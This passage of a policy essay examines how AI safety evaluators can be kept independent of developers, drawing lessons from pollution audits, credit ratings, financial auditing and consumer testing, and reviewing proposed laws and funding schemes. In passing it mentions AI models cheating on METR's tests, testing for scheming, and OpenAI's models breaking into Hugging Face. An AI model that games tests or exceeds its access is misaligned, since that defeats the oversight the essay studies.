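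India's national government issued its own audit rules in August 2025. According to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*, these rules also assign auditors at random, and a government officer's findings prevail over an auditor's if the two disagree. The government can therefore correct a false report, but only if an officer has inspected the plant.

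### Credit ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. That judgment is more like an AI risk assessment than a pollution reading is. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while its rival Standard and Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

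Before S&P changed how it charged in 1974, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterwards they rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. Moody's didn't change how it charged that year, so it serves as the comparison, like the newspapers that kept their owners. The increase in S&P's ratings saved a typical issuer about 0.1 percentage points of interest, or $51,000 a year, which implies a bond issue of around $51 million.

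In the version published in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) report that S&P raised its ratings only where its conflict of interest was larger, meaning for bonds likely to bring it higher fees or bonds of lower credit quality. If S&P had just become more optimistic, its ratings of other bonds would probably have risen too.

In *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, Bonsall (2014) suggests that the ratings may have risen because issuers with a contract share more confidential information with the agency, helping it judge bonds better. Bonsall found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. S&P's earlier ratings may therefore have been too low because it had too little information. The pattern across bonds doesn't settle the question, since confidential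 information may also help most with bonds of lower credit quality. Better information and some favouritism could both have raised the ratings.

The bond studies suggest that a closer relationship can make a tester both more lenient and better informed. AI evaluators face the same trade-off, because they get confidential information by staying on good terms with developers.

The effect in the 1970s was modest. Kalkar and colleagues describe how, before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank selling securities backed by risky mortgages could respond to one agency's refusal to give them the top rating by going to another that would. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the main agencies to agree to charge for their work up front. An agency would then earn something even if the bank disliked its rating, but the bank could still take its next deal elsewhere.

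### Financial auditing after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been earning $25 million a year for auditing Enron and $27 million for consulting. Together these fees were less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was far more important to the Houston partners who ran the audit. An AI evaluator that limits how much of its income comes from one developer could have the same problem if a single team or a manager's bonus depends on that developer.

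Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It barred audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and required the lead partner on an audit to be replaced after five years. It also moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of outside directors. A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects the auditors. Companies pay for it through a compulsory levy, so they can't punish it by withholding money.

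The act still lets companies pay their own auditors and keep the same firm for decades. Three former heads of the SEC supported making companies change firms regularly, but Congress didn't require it. Under the act, Andersen would have lost most of its $27 million in consulting fees but would still have had $25 million a year in audit fees to protect.

It is hard to tell how much the act improved audits, because it covered nearly every listed American company at about the same time, leaving few for comparison. The number of companies that had to correct past accounts peaked in 2006 and then fell, which could mean that companies made fewer mistakes or that auditors caught fewer.

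In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Some countries, including China, refused to let the PCAOB inspect these auditors, while others allowed it. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Clients chose and paid their auditors in both groups, so the study suggests that inspection helps even under that arrangement. But countries that blocked inspectors may also have had weaker auditors for other reasons.

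The inspectors still find many poor audits. The PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. These rates overstate the problem, since inspectors deliberately choose many riskier audits, and a deficiency usually means that the auditor had too little evidence, not that the accounts were wrong. Brundage and colleagues also note complaints that auditors tick boxes and miss larger problems, and that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. For years, EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a payments company that collapsed in 2020 because €1.9 billion it claimed to hold probably didn't exist.

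### Testers paid by users or insurers

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit founded in 1936, tests products such as cars and washing machines. It accepts no advertising, and it buys the products it rates in ordinary shops so that manufacturers can't send it specially prepared ones. Most of its income comes from subscribers, along with donations and grants, so a manufacturer such as Toyota has no contract to cancel after a bad review.

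Consumer Reports earns commissions when readers buy products through some links on its website, so it gains a little from recommending something rather than nothing. Alarming results may also attract subscribers and donors. Suzuki sued Consumer Reports in 1996, alleging that it had changed a driving test until Suzuki's Samurai tipped over and had then used the result to raise money. Consumer Reports denied rigging the test, and the two sides settled in 2004 without a court deciding who was right.

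In January 2007, Consumer Reports reported that most of the infant car seats it had tested failed in crashes at ordinary speeds. The federal road safety agency checked the work and found that the side-impact tests had simulated a crash at more than 70 miles per hour instead of the intended 38. Consumer Reports withdrew the article within two weeks. No carmaker or seat manufacturer had paid for the tests, but this independence didn't prevent the mistake. It was corrected because an outside agency had the equipment to check the results.

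Subscriptions have the same weakness as benchmark sales, because many people can use the results without paying. Economists often cite this as a reason rating agencies stopped charging investors in the 1970s, when photocopiers made ratings easy to share.

Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Because they pay when cars crash, its interests are close to those of drivers, but not identical. Insurers benefit from cars that are cheap to repair and from measures that reduce claims, such as speed cameras, but they don't pay the extra price of a safer car. They may also gain less from safety in the long run than it seems, since competition forces them to lower premiums when claims fall.

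Because the institute doesn't need carmakers' money, it can introduce tests that most cars fail. In 2012 it began crashing cars into a barrier that struck only the driver's-side quarter of the front. Only three of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury models earned one of the top two ratings. Carmakers soon strengthened their designs, but some did so only on the tested side. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had top marks on the driver's side, and only one did equally well. It then added a passenger-side rating. An AI developer can get a similarly narrow improvement by training a model to pass a known benchmark, even if the tester is independent.

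### How far these lessons apply to AI

User-funded testing should work well for AI products that anyone can buy. A nonprofit could subscribe to the main chatbots anonymously and publish comparisons, as Consumer Reports does with dishwashers, but it couldn't buy an unreleased model. The institute's approach also depends on insurers having large losses to avoid. An insurer that excludes AI from its policies, or limits what it will pay, has little reason to fund research into harm it won't cover.

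Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and colleges to check their work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on safety testing of leading AI models, and many of their organizations specialize. If only one organization can test competently for scheming, random assignment will pick it every time, and no one else will be qualified to repeat its work.

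Repeating a measurement is in one way easier with AI than with pollution. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, so the colleges could never measure exactly what the auditor had. A developer can keep a copy of a model so that a second team can ask it the same questions as often as necessary, but the developer has to agree to this. Brundage and colleagues report that developers sometimes update a model in the middle of an evaluation, and that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. The typical repeat measurement in Gujarat came ten days after the audit, and an AI product might have changed by then.

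The colleges could also compare each reading with a legal limit, such as 150 milligrams of dust per cubic metre. AI evaluators have few such limits and often disagree on what to measure. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, so another evaluator could repeat the test correctly and report a very different number. Brundage and colleagues add that evaluators often don't state the standard for passing.

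Repeat checks could still work for narrower questions, such as whether a safeguard blocks a particular list of attacks. They would be much less useful for judging whether a model's overall risks are acceptable, which is often the most important question.

Credit ratings also involve judgment, but researchers can check them against later defaults. Suppose an agency gives each of 1,000 bonds a 1 percent chance of default when the true chance is 2 percent. About 20 will default instead of the expected 10, and the error will probably show. Suppose an evaluator makes the same mistake about the chance that each of five AI models will cause a disaster. The chance of no disaster is 95 percent if the evaluator is right and 90 percent if the true risk is twice as high. The absence of a disaster would therefore hardly help distinguish a careful evaluator from one who was too lenient.

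Honest AI tests might also change developers' behaviour less than honest audits changed the behaviour of Gujarat's factories. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution because the regulator could shut off their electricity. A developer that faces no penalty for a bad result may only have to worry about how its customers react, and customers won't see the results for a model the developer uses only internally.

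Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer works, so assigning a new one at random every year could lower the quality of the tests. For complex audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year. A developer couldn't replace its evaluator during a long assignment, but the evaluator might still hope to sell the developer something else, as Apollo Research could with its monitoring product. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act addresses that kind of conflict with its ban on consulting, and AI evaluators would need a similar rule even if someone other than the developer chose and paid them.

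## Rules and institutions proposed for independent AI testing

AI evaluators have written some rules for themselves, and researchers and lawmakers have proposed stricter ones. The stricter proposals would take away developers' control over choosing evaluators, paying them or granting them access. Each would give more influence to someone else, such as an industry association, an insurer or a government minister.

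### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum issued AEF-1 in late 2025 as a set of minimum conditions for an independent outside evaluation. Its authors include staff of METR, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), and of SecureBio, which has tested several models before their release. SecureBio sets out the standard under five headings. Adan and colleagues and Kalkar and colleagues add some of the specific requirements:

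- Access and resources: the evaluator can put any question to the model and can ideally inspect its internal workings, with enough computing power and time to follow up surprises.
- Conflicts of interest: nobody evaluates a company in which they or an immediate relative directly own shares.
- Analytic autonomy: the evaluator decides what to test, how to test it and how to present the results.
- Transparent methods and results: readers learn enough about the tests to interpret the scores.
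- Sensitive information: the evaluator protects dangerous details and trade secrets.

SecureBio applies these conditions in its own evaluations. It asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters, to see what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards. Some companies cover the cost of the tests and others pay nothing, and SecureBio discloses which. Developers see a draft and can point out confidential business information, but they can't have a finding removed just because it is unfavourable. SecureBio tells readers whether redactions materially affect its conclusions, and it publishes its own report alongside the developer's to keep its findings from being taken out of context.

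AEF-1 protects an evaluator's findings better than it protects the evaluator's access to models. SecureBio can request an unfiltered model, but if the developer refuses, it can do little more than tell readers about the refusal. Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time and presupposes an evaluator that already has access. Even if an evaluator meets every condition, the developer could invite someone else for the next evaluation. SecureBio also judges for itself whether it has met the standard.

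The forum has since set conditions for evaluators who work inside a developer's offices. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, these evaluators should avoid significant commercial ties to the company and payments that depend on the result. Accenture would have trouble meeting the first condition because it has a joint business group with Anthropic.

### An overseer for auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", similar to the PCAOB in financial auditing, to check auditors' work. The government would give final approval to its standards, and a bad auditor could lose its accreditation. This would remove the weakness of self-declared standards, though only for auditors who need accreditation to get work.

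Brundage and colleagues also propose four assurance levels, which would show readers how far an audit relied on the developer. At the first, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe a particular system. At the second, auditors see more confidential information, take fewer of the company's statements on trust and examine the company as a whole. An audit at the fourth level could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and consider the third and fourth not yet feasible. A favourable audit at the first level would therefore not rule out that the company had misled its auditor.

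They are less definite about money. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. In the meantime, an auditor could limit how much it earns from each client. Under international ethics rules for accountants, the threshold for fees from a listed audit client is 15 percent of the firm's total fees. A firm that exceeds it with the same client for five years in a row generally has to give up that audit.

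A limit like that would be hard for AI evaluators to meet. If five developers each supplied the maximum of 15 percent of an evaluator's income, it would have to get the remaining quarter elsewhere. It could sell tests to banks or hospitals that use AI, or accept donations. The limit would reduce the damage that one angry developer could do, but the evaluator would still get most of its money from the industry it tests.

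Brundage and colleagues also want AI companies, charities, investors and insurers to fund public studies of audit quality. If AI companies supplied most of that money, the people checking the auditors could come to depend on the industry too.

### Pooled funds and insurers

A common fund would separate each evaluator's income from the developer it tests. Tech Policy Press suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could start such a fund by bringing those companies together and providing the initial funding.

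A voluntary fund weakens a developer's threat to stop paying but doesn't remove it. Suppose the fund's largest contributor provides 40 percent of its budget and leaves in protest at a harsh report. If the fund then cuts every grant by 40 percent, an evaluator with a $5 million grant loses $2 million. The evaluator would have lost all $5 million if the company had been paying it directly.

Developers would also keep collective influence over the fund if they ran it. *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) describes the Frontier Model Forum as "industry-supported" and presents the consensus of its member companies. If the forum chose which evaluators received grants, no single developer could pick its own lenient tester, but the members could together favour testers who ask easy questions. They would all benefit, much as all the television networks benefited from free airwaves.

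Other industries have tried to keep funders out of decisions. Kalkar and colleagues describe the trust that pays for Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that hears appeals against Meta's decisions to remove or keep users' posts. Meta put $130 million into the trust to cover six years and can't take it back. The trust employs the board's members, and its trustees must agree before a member's contract ends early. Meta therefore can't dismiss a member who criticizes it, but the board will eventually close if Meta stops adding money. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from the American government and carmakers. One committee oversees its research and a separate one reviews the results, and neither answers to the sponsors.

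Insurers could pay for tests, or refuse to insure a developer until someone had tested its models. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require developers that sell to the state to carry insurance that explicitly covers those risks. Two of the paper's authors work at the AI Underwriting Company, which arranges insurance for AI agents and could gain from such a requirement.

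An insurer would lose money if its evaluator missed a serious danger, so it has a better reason than a developer does to want an honest test. But if a policy pays out at most $500 million and an accident costs $10 billion, others bear 95 percent of the loss. A developer could also shop around for an insurer with lenient evaluators. And an insurer has little reason to publish what it learns, because knowing more about a risk than its competitors do helps it set better prices.

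### A levy and assigned evaluators

The most detailed plan for taking both choice and payment away from developers comes from Kalkar and colleagues (November 2026). It relies on independent verification organizations, which are licensed groups of experts that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. An evaluation would work roughly as follows:

1. A law obliges companies to pay a fee in advance. The fee depends on the amount and difficulty of the testing their systems need.
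2. An oversight body decides which evaluators qualify for which kinds of work. It does no evaluations itself.
3. A separately governed fund administrator invites bids. Each evaluator submits a plan that sets out the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence it needs.
4. A committee chooses among the qualified bidders. The company can object to a documented conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but it can't propose someone it prefers.
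5. If the company withholds evidence, an arbitrator makes a binding decision about whether it must hand it over.
6. The administrator pays the evaluator as it completes stages of the agreed work. The evaluator earns no more for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

This design would prevent a developer from rewarding a lenient evaluator with another contract. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block its use. Repeat tests matter because the reforms that reduced false pollution reports in Gujarat included both random assignment and repeat measurements. Evaluators also couldn't sell advice to the companies they test.

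Under the plan, if a company withheld information, an evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, and the company would not pass. A silent exit, by contrast, allows a company to avoid a bad result without the public learning anything.

The public would still see only part of the findings. The company and the oversight body would receive the full report, and regulators or courts could get it if the company had something to correct. Everyone else would get a short statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits, along with anonymous summaries of many evaluations. Readers could learn that a product had failed but might not see enough evidence to judge whether the evaluator was right.

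Political influence would replace some of the developers' influence. Kalkar and colleagues want a public body to approve the fund's budget and fees, as the SEC does for the PCAOB. The SEC can also remove the PCAOB's leaders, and it dismissed the chairman in June 2021, five months after a new president took office. Companies would still lobby over the size of the fee and what it pays for. American drug companies have paid fees for the review of new medicines since 1992. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the regulator negotiates its review-speed targets with the industry.

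Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies in their plan don't exist yet. They propose grants for new evaluators, which could ease the shortage of qualified evaluators after a few years. Some of the authors work for evaluation organizations that might apply for this money, so they have a stake in the design as well.

### What current laws require

Several laws and codes mention independent evaluators, but few explain in detail what independence means. One entry in the table, an Ohio bill, isn't law.

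| Text | Who has to have an evaluation | What it requires of evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign the code | Being "adequately qualified", independent and external |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, every year from 2028 | Being "competent" and "financially independent" of developers |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | "Expertise, independence, and documented methods" |
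| Connecticut HB 5222 | Nobody | State approval, for up to five organizations in a pilot |
| Ohio HB 628 (proposed) | Nobody | Independence from the AI industry and rigorous methods |

The EU code leaves it to the developer to find an evaluator. A developer can go without one if its model is similar to a model already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help the field grow.

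The Illinois law requires a large developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of its compliance, as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Since the developer retains the auditor, "financially independent" presumably can't exclude everyone the developer pays. The phrase clearly excludes an auditor that the developer owns, but regulators or courts may have to decide whether it also excludes one that earns half its income from the developer or sells it monitoring software.

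The audit is also narrow. The law requires developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks only whether they comply with the law. A developer with a weak plan might pass by following it, and even a completely independent auditor could have no reason to tell the public that the plan was inadequate.

California passed a law in September 2026 that lets a state agency approve verification organizations, but developers don't have to use one. A companion law requires AI auditors to register by 2029. Illinois requires audits but doesn't name an agency to approve the auditors. A state that required audits by approved auditors could keep unqualified ones out, though developers could still pick the most lenient of those approved.

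Connecticut lets companies use a successful verification as supporting evidence if someone sues them. This encourages companies to volunteer for verification, but it also makes a lenient evaluator more valuable to them.

### Proposals in Washington

The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement with AI companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. They also set January dates for standards on controlling their models and for board reviews. The companies will therefore choose auditors before settling some of the standards those auditors might apply. The agreement is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so a company that missed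 the deadline would mainly risk embarrassment and the government's displeasure.

Critics had asked for more before the companies set these deadlines. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to the Senate from a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute. The coalition called for mandatory, independent audits and safety standards set by the government, arguing that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow.

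*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ on who would do the testing.

| Bill | Who tests | What the government decides |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards, and whether to block a model |
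| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Whether to license each advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | Whether to block a model, but no binding federal standards |

The bills that rely on verification organizations leave open who picks and pays these organizations. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would have had the Commerce Department license them and required very large developers to get an assessment every six months. As in California, a license wouldn't stop developers from shopping among approved evaluators. An earlier draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have protected verification organizations from lawsuits except for willful misconduct. That would stop a developer from suing over a harsh report, but it would also protect an evaluator that carelessly approved a dangerous model.

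The SAFE AI Act would prevent shopping for evaluators because developers couldn't choose among the government's. Those evaluators could also test models before a company used them internally, when no customer could test them. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills but criticise it for delaying most of its measures by 18 months.

#### Evaluators inside companies

American regulators already place inspectors inside some businesses. At least two work at every nuclear power plant, and others are permanently stationed at the largest banks. They can see ordinary practice and follow up problems without arranging a new visit each time. An AI evaluator learns much less from a short visit. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days instead of the planned two. They couldn't question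 the model involved or directly examine some of the relevant data.

Evaluators who work at the company for longer would get better access but could form personal ties there. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests rotating evaluators, making them wait before they join the developer or a competitor, and having colleagues outside the company review their findings. Rotation may be difficult while experts are scarce, and each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems from scratch. Outside reviewers wouldn't have that problem, but they would see only what their colleague chose to record.

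Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company in September 2026 to hosting evaluators permanently, giving them desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its own risk staff. Anthropic could withdraw this promise at any time, so a legal duty would be more dependable. Amodei called for one in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

#### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

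Amodei's November plan would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government block risky training and make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term means that a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control, often by imposing rules that hurt their smaller rivals.

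Rules like these could hurt smaller rivals because part of the cost is the same whatever a company's size. If hosting evaluators costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion and 20 percent for one that earns $100 million. Lawmakers can reduce this effect by exempting smaller developers, as Illinois does, or by charging fees on a sliding scale. With an exemption, a developer just below the threshold might avoid growing past it, but it wouldn't have to pay for evaluators it couldn't afford.

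A different criticism is that Anthropic wants weak rules. Hashim (2026) argued this in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, about a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in October, before Amodei's essay. According to Kalkar and colleagues, that draft would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A threshold this high would make honest evaluations less useful, because the government couldn't act on some serious dangers that testers found.

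Anthropic has a conflict of interest when it proposes rules for its own industry, but this doesn't show that the rules are bad. The November plan would give outsiders more power over Anthropic than they have now, which is hard to explain as simple self-protection. The plan might still help Anthropic if rivals found the rules more costly. A more specific test of the plan's independence is whether Anthropic could still choose its evaluators under a new law. If it could, it would keep much of its current influence.

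### Government testers

A government can test AI models itself. Its staff don't need a developer's contract or a donor's approval, and a law can give them access that no private evaluator could demand. Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a task force that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million. The institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

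Although both agencies are publicly funded, neither has a general right to test unreleased models. Like METR, they have depended largely on voluntary agreements with developers, who haven't always cooperated. In April 2024 *Politico* reported that several leading developers had yet to give the British institute the early access they had promised.

The American agency has also used a private tester. Scale AI announced in *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* that developers could have it test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the agency, which was then called the US AI Safety Institute. Developers could therefore keep bad results from the agency. Meta bought its stake in Scale a few months after the agreement, which shows why a government that hires outside testers also needs rules on who owns them.

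Government testers also answer to politicians who may want national companies to succeed. In 2025 the Commerce Department gave CAISI its present name and told it to guard against foreign rules that burden American technology. That September, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were worse than American ones in performance and security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick welcomed the report as evidence of American dominance. CAISI described its methods, and its findings may well have been correct. But finding the Chinese models safer would have been awkward for the department, so readers have some reason to want a second opinion.

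The British government has a similar interest. In February 2025, when it gave the AI Security Institute its current name, it also announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. The institute therefore tests models from a company that the government hopes will help improve those services. This is a weaker tie than a contract between the evaluator and the developer, because the institute's budget doesn't depend on Anthropic. But ministers might still prefer that a critical report not appear around the time they announce such a partnership.

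Several governments present evaluation partly as a way to encourage the use of AI. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives building trust and supporting "confident adoption" as reasons for the work of the network's ten members, which include Britain and the United States. Honest tests can encourage adoption by showing which products deserve trust, but a bad result would encourage it less than a good one.

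Smaller countries may also depend on larger ones for testing. Singapore and Britain led a joint test of AI agents in 2025. Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and translated data, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran any models. Kenya may not have been able to repeat the test or check the results itself.

The European Commission has stronger legal powers under the EU's AI Act, which lets it evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint outside experts to do so. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft rules under which the Commission could examine a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the computers it runs on, and obtain any access the developer gives its own employees. Developers couldn't respond to a harsh report by refusing the next test. The Commission also has less reason to protect American developers, though it might be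 tempted to be lenient with a European one such as Mistral.

Legal powers don't guarantee that a government agency will test well. Agencies have trouble matching developers' salaries, and their budgets can shrink after an election. Their officials also need cooling-off periods, like private evaluators. An agency with full access to a model might learn less than a private evaluator with limited access but stronger staff. Having both kinds of evaluator would help, especially if they could publish different conclusions about the same model.

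### What each arrangement leaves open

In the table below, "removed" means an arrangement would end a developer's influence through that kind of tie if it worked as written. "Reduced" means it would weaken the tie, and "open" means it would do little about the tie. The ratings are rough, and a badly written law could make any of them worse. The last column shows who would have the most influence over the tester.

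| Arrangement | Ownership | Revenue | Access | Publication | Personal ties | Main remaining influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Reduced | Reduced | Open | Reduced | Reduced | Developers, through access |
| Accredited auditors with an overseer | Reduced | Open unless payment changes | Open if audits are voluntary | Reduced | Reduced | Developers, as clients |
| Required audits by an auditor the developer hires | Reduced | Open | Reduced | Depends on the law | Depends on the law | Developers, as clients |
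| Voluntary pooled fund | Open | Reduced | Open | Open | Open | The largest contributors |
| Levy with assigned evaluators | Reduced | Removed | Removed | Reduced | Reduced | The fund's managers and politicians |
| Payment by insurers | Open | Reduced | Reduced | Open | Open | Insurers |
| Government testers with voluntary agreements | Removed | Removed | Open | Open | Reduced | Developers and ministers |
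| Government testers with legal powers | Removed | Removed | Removed | Reduced | Reduced | Ministers |
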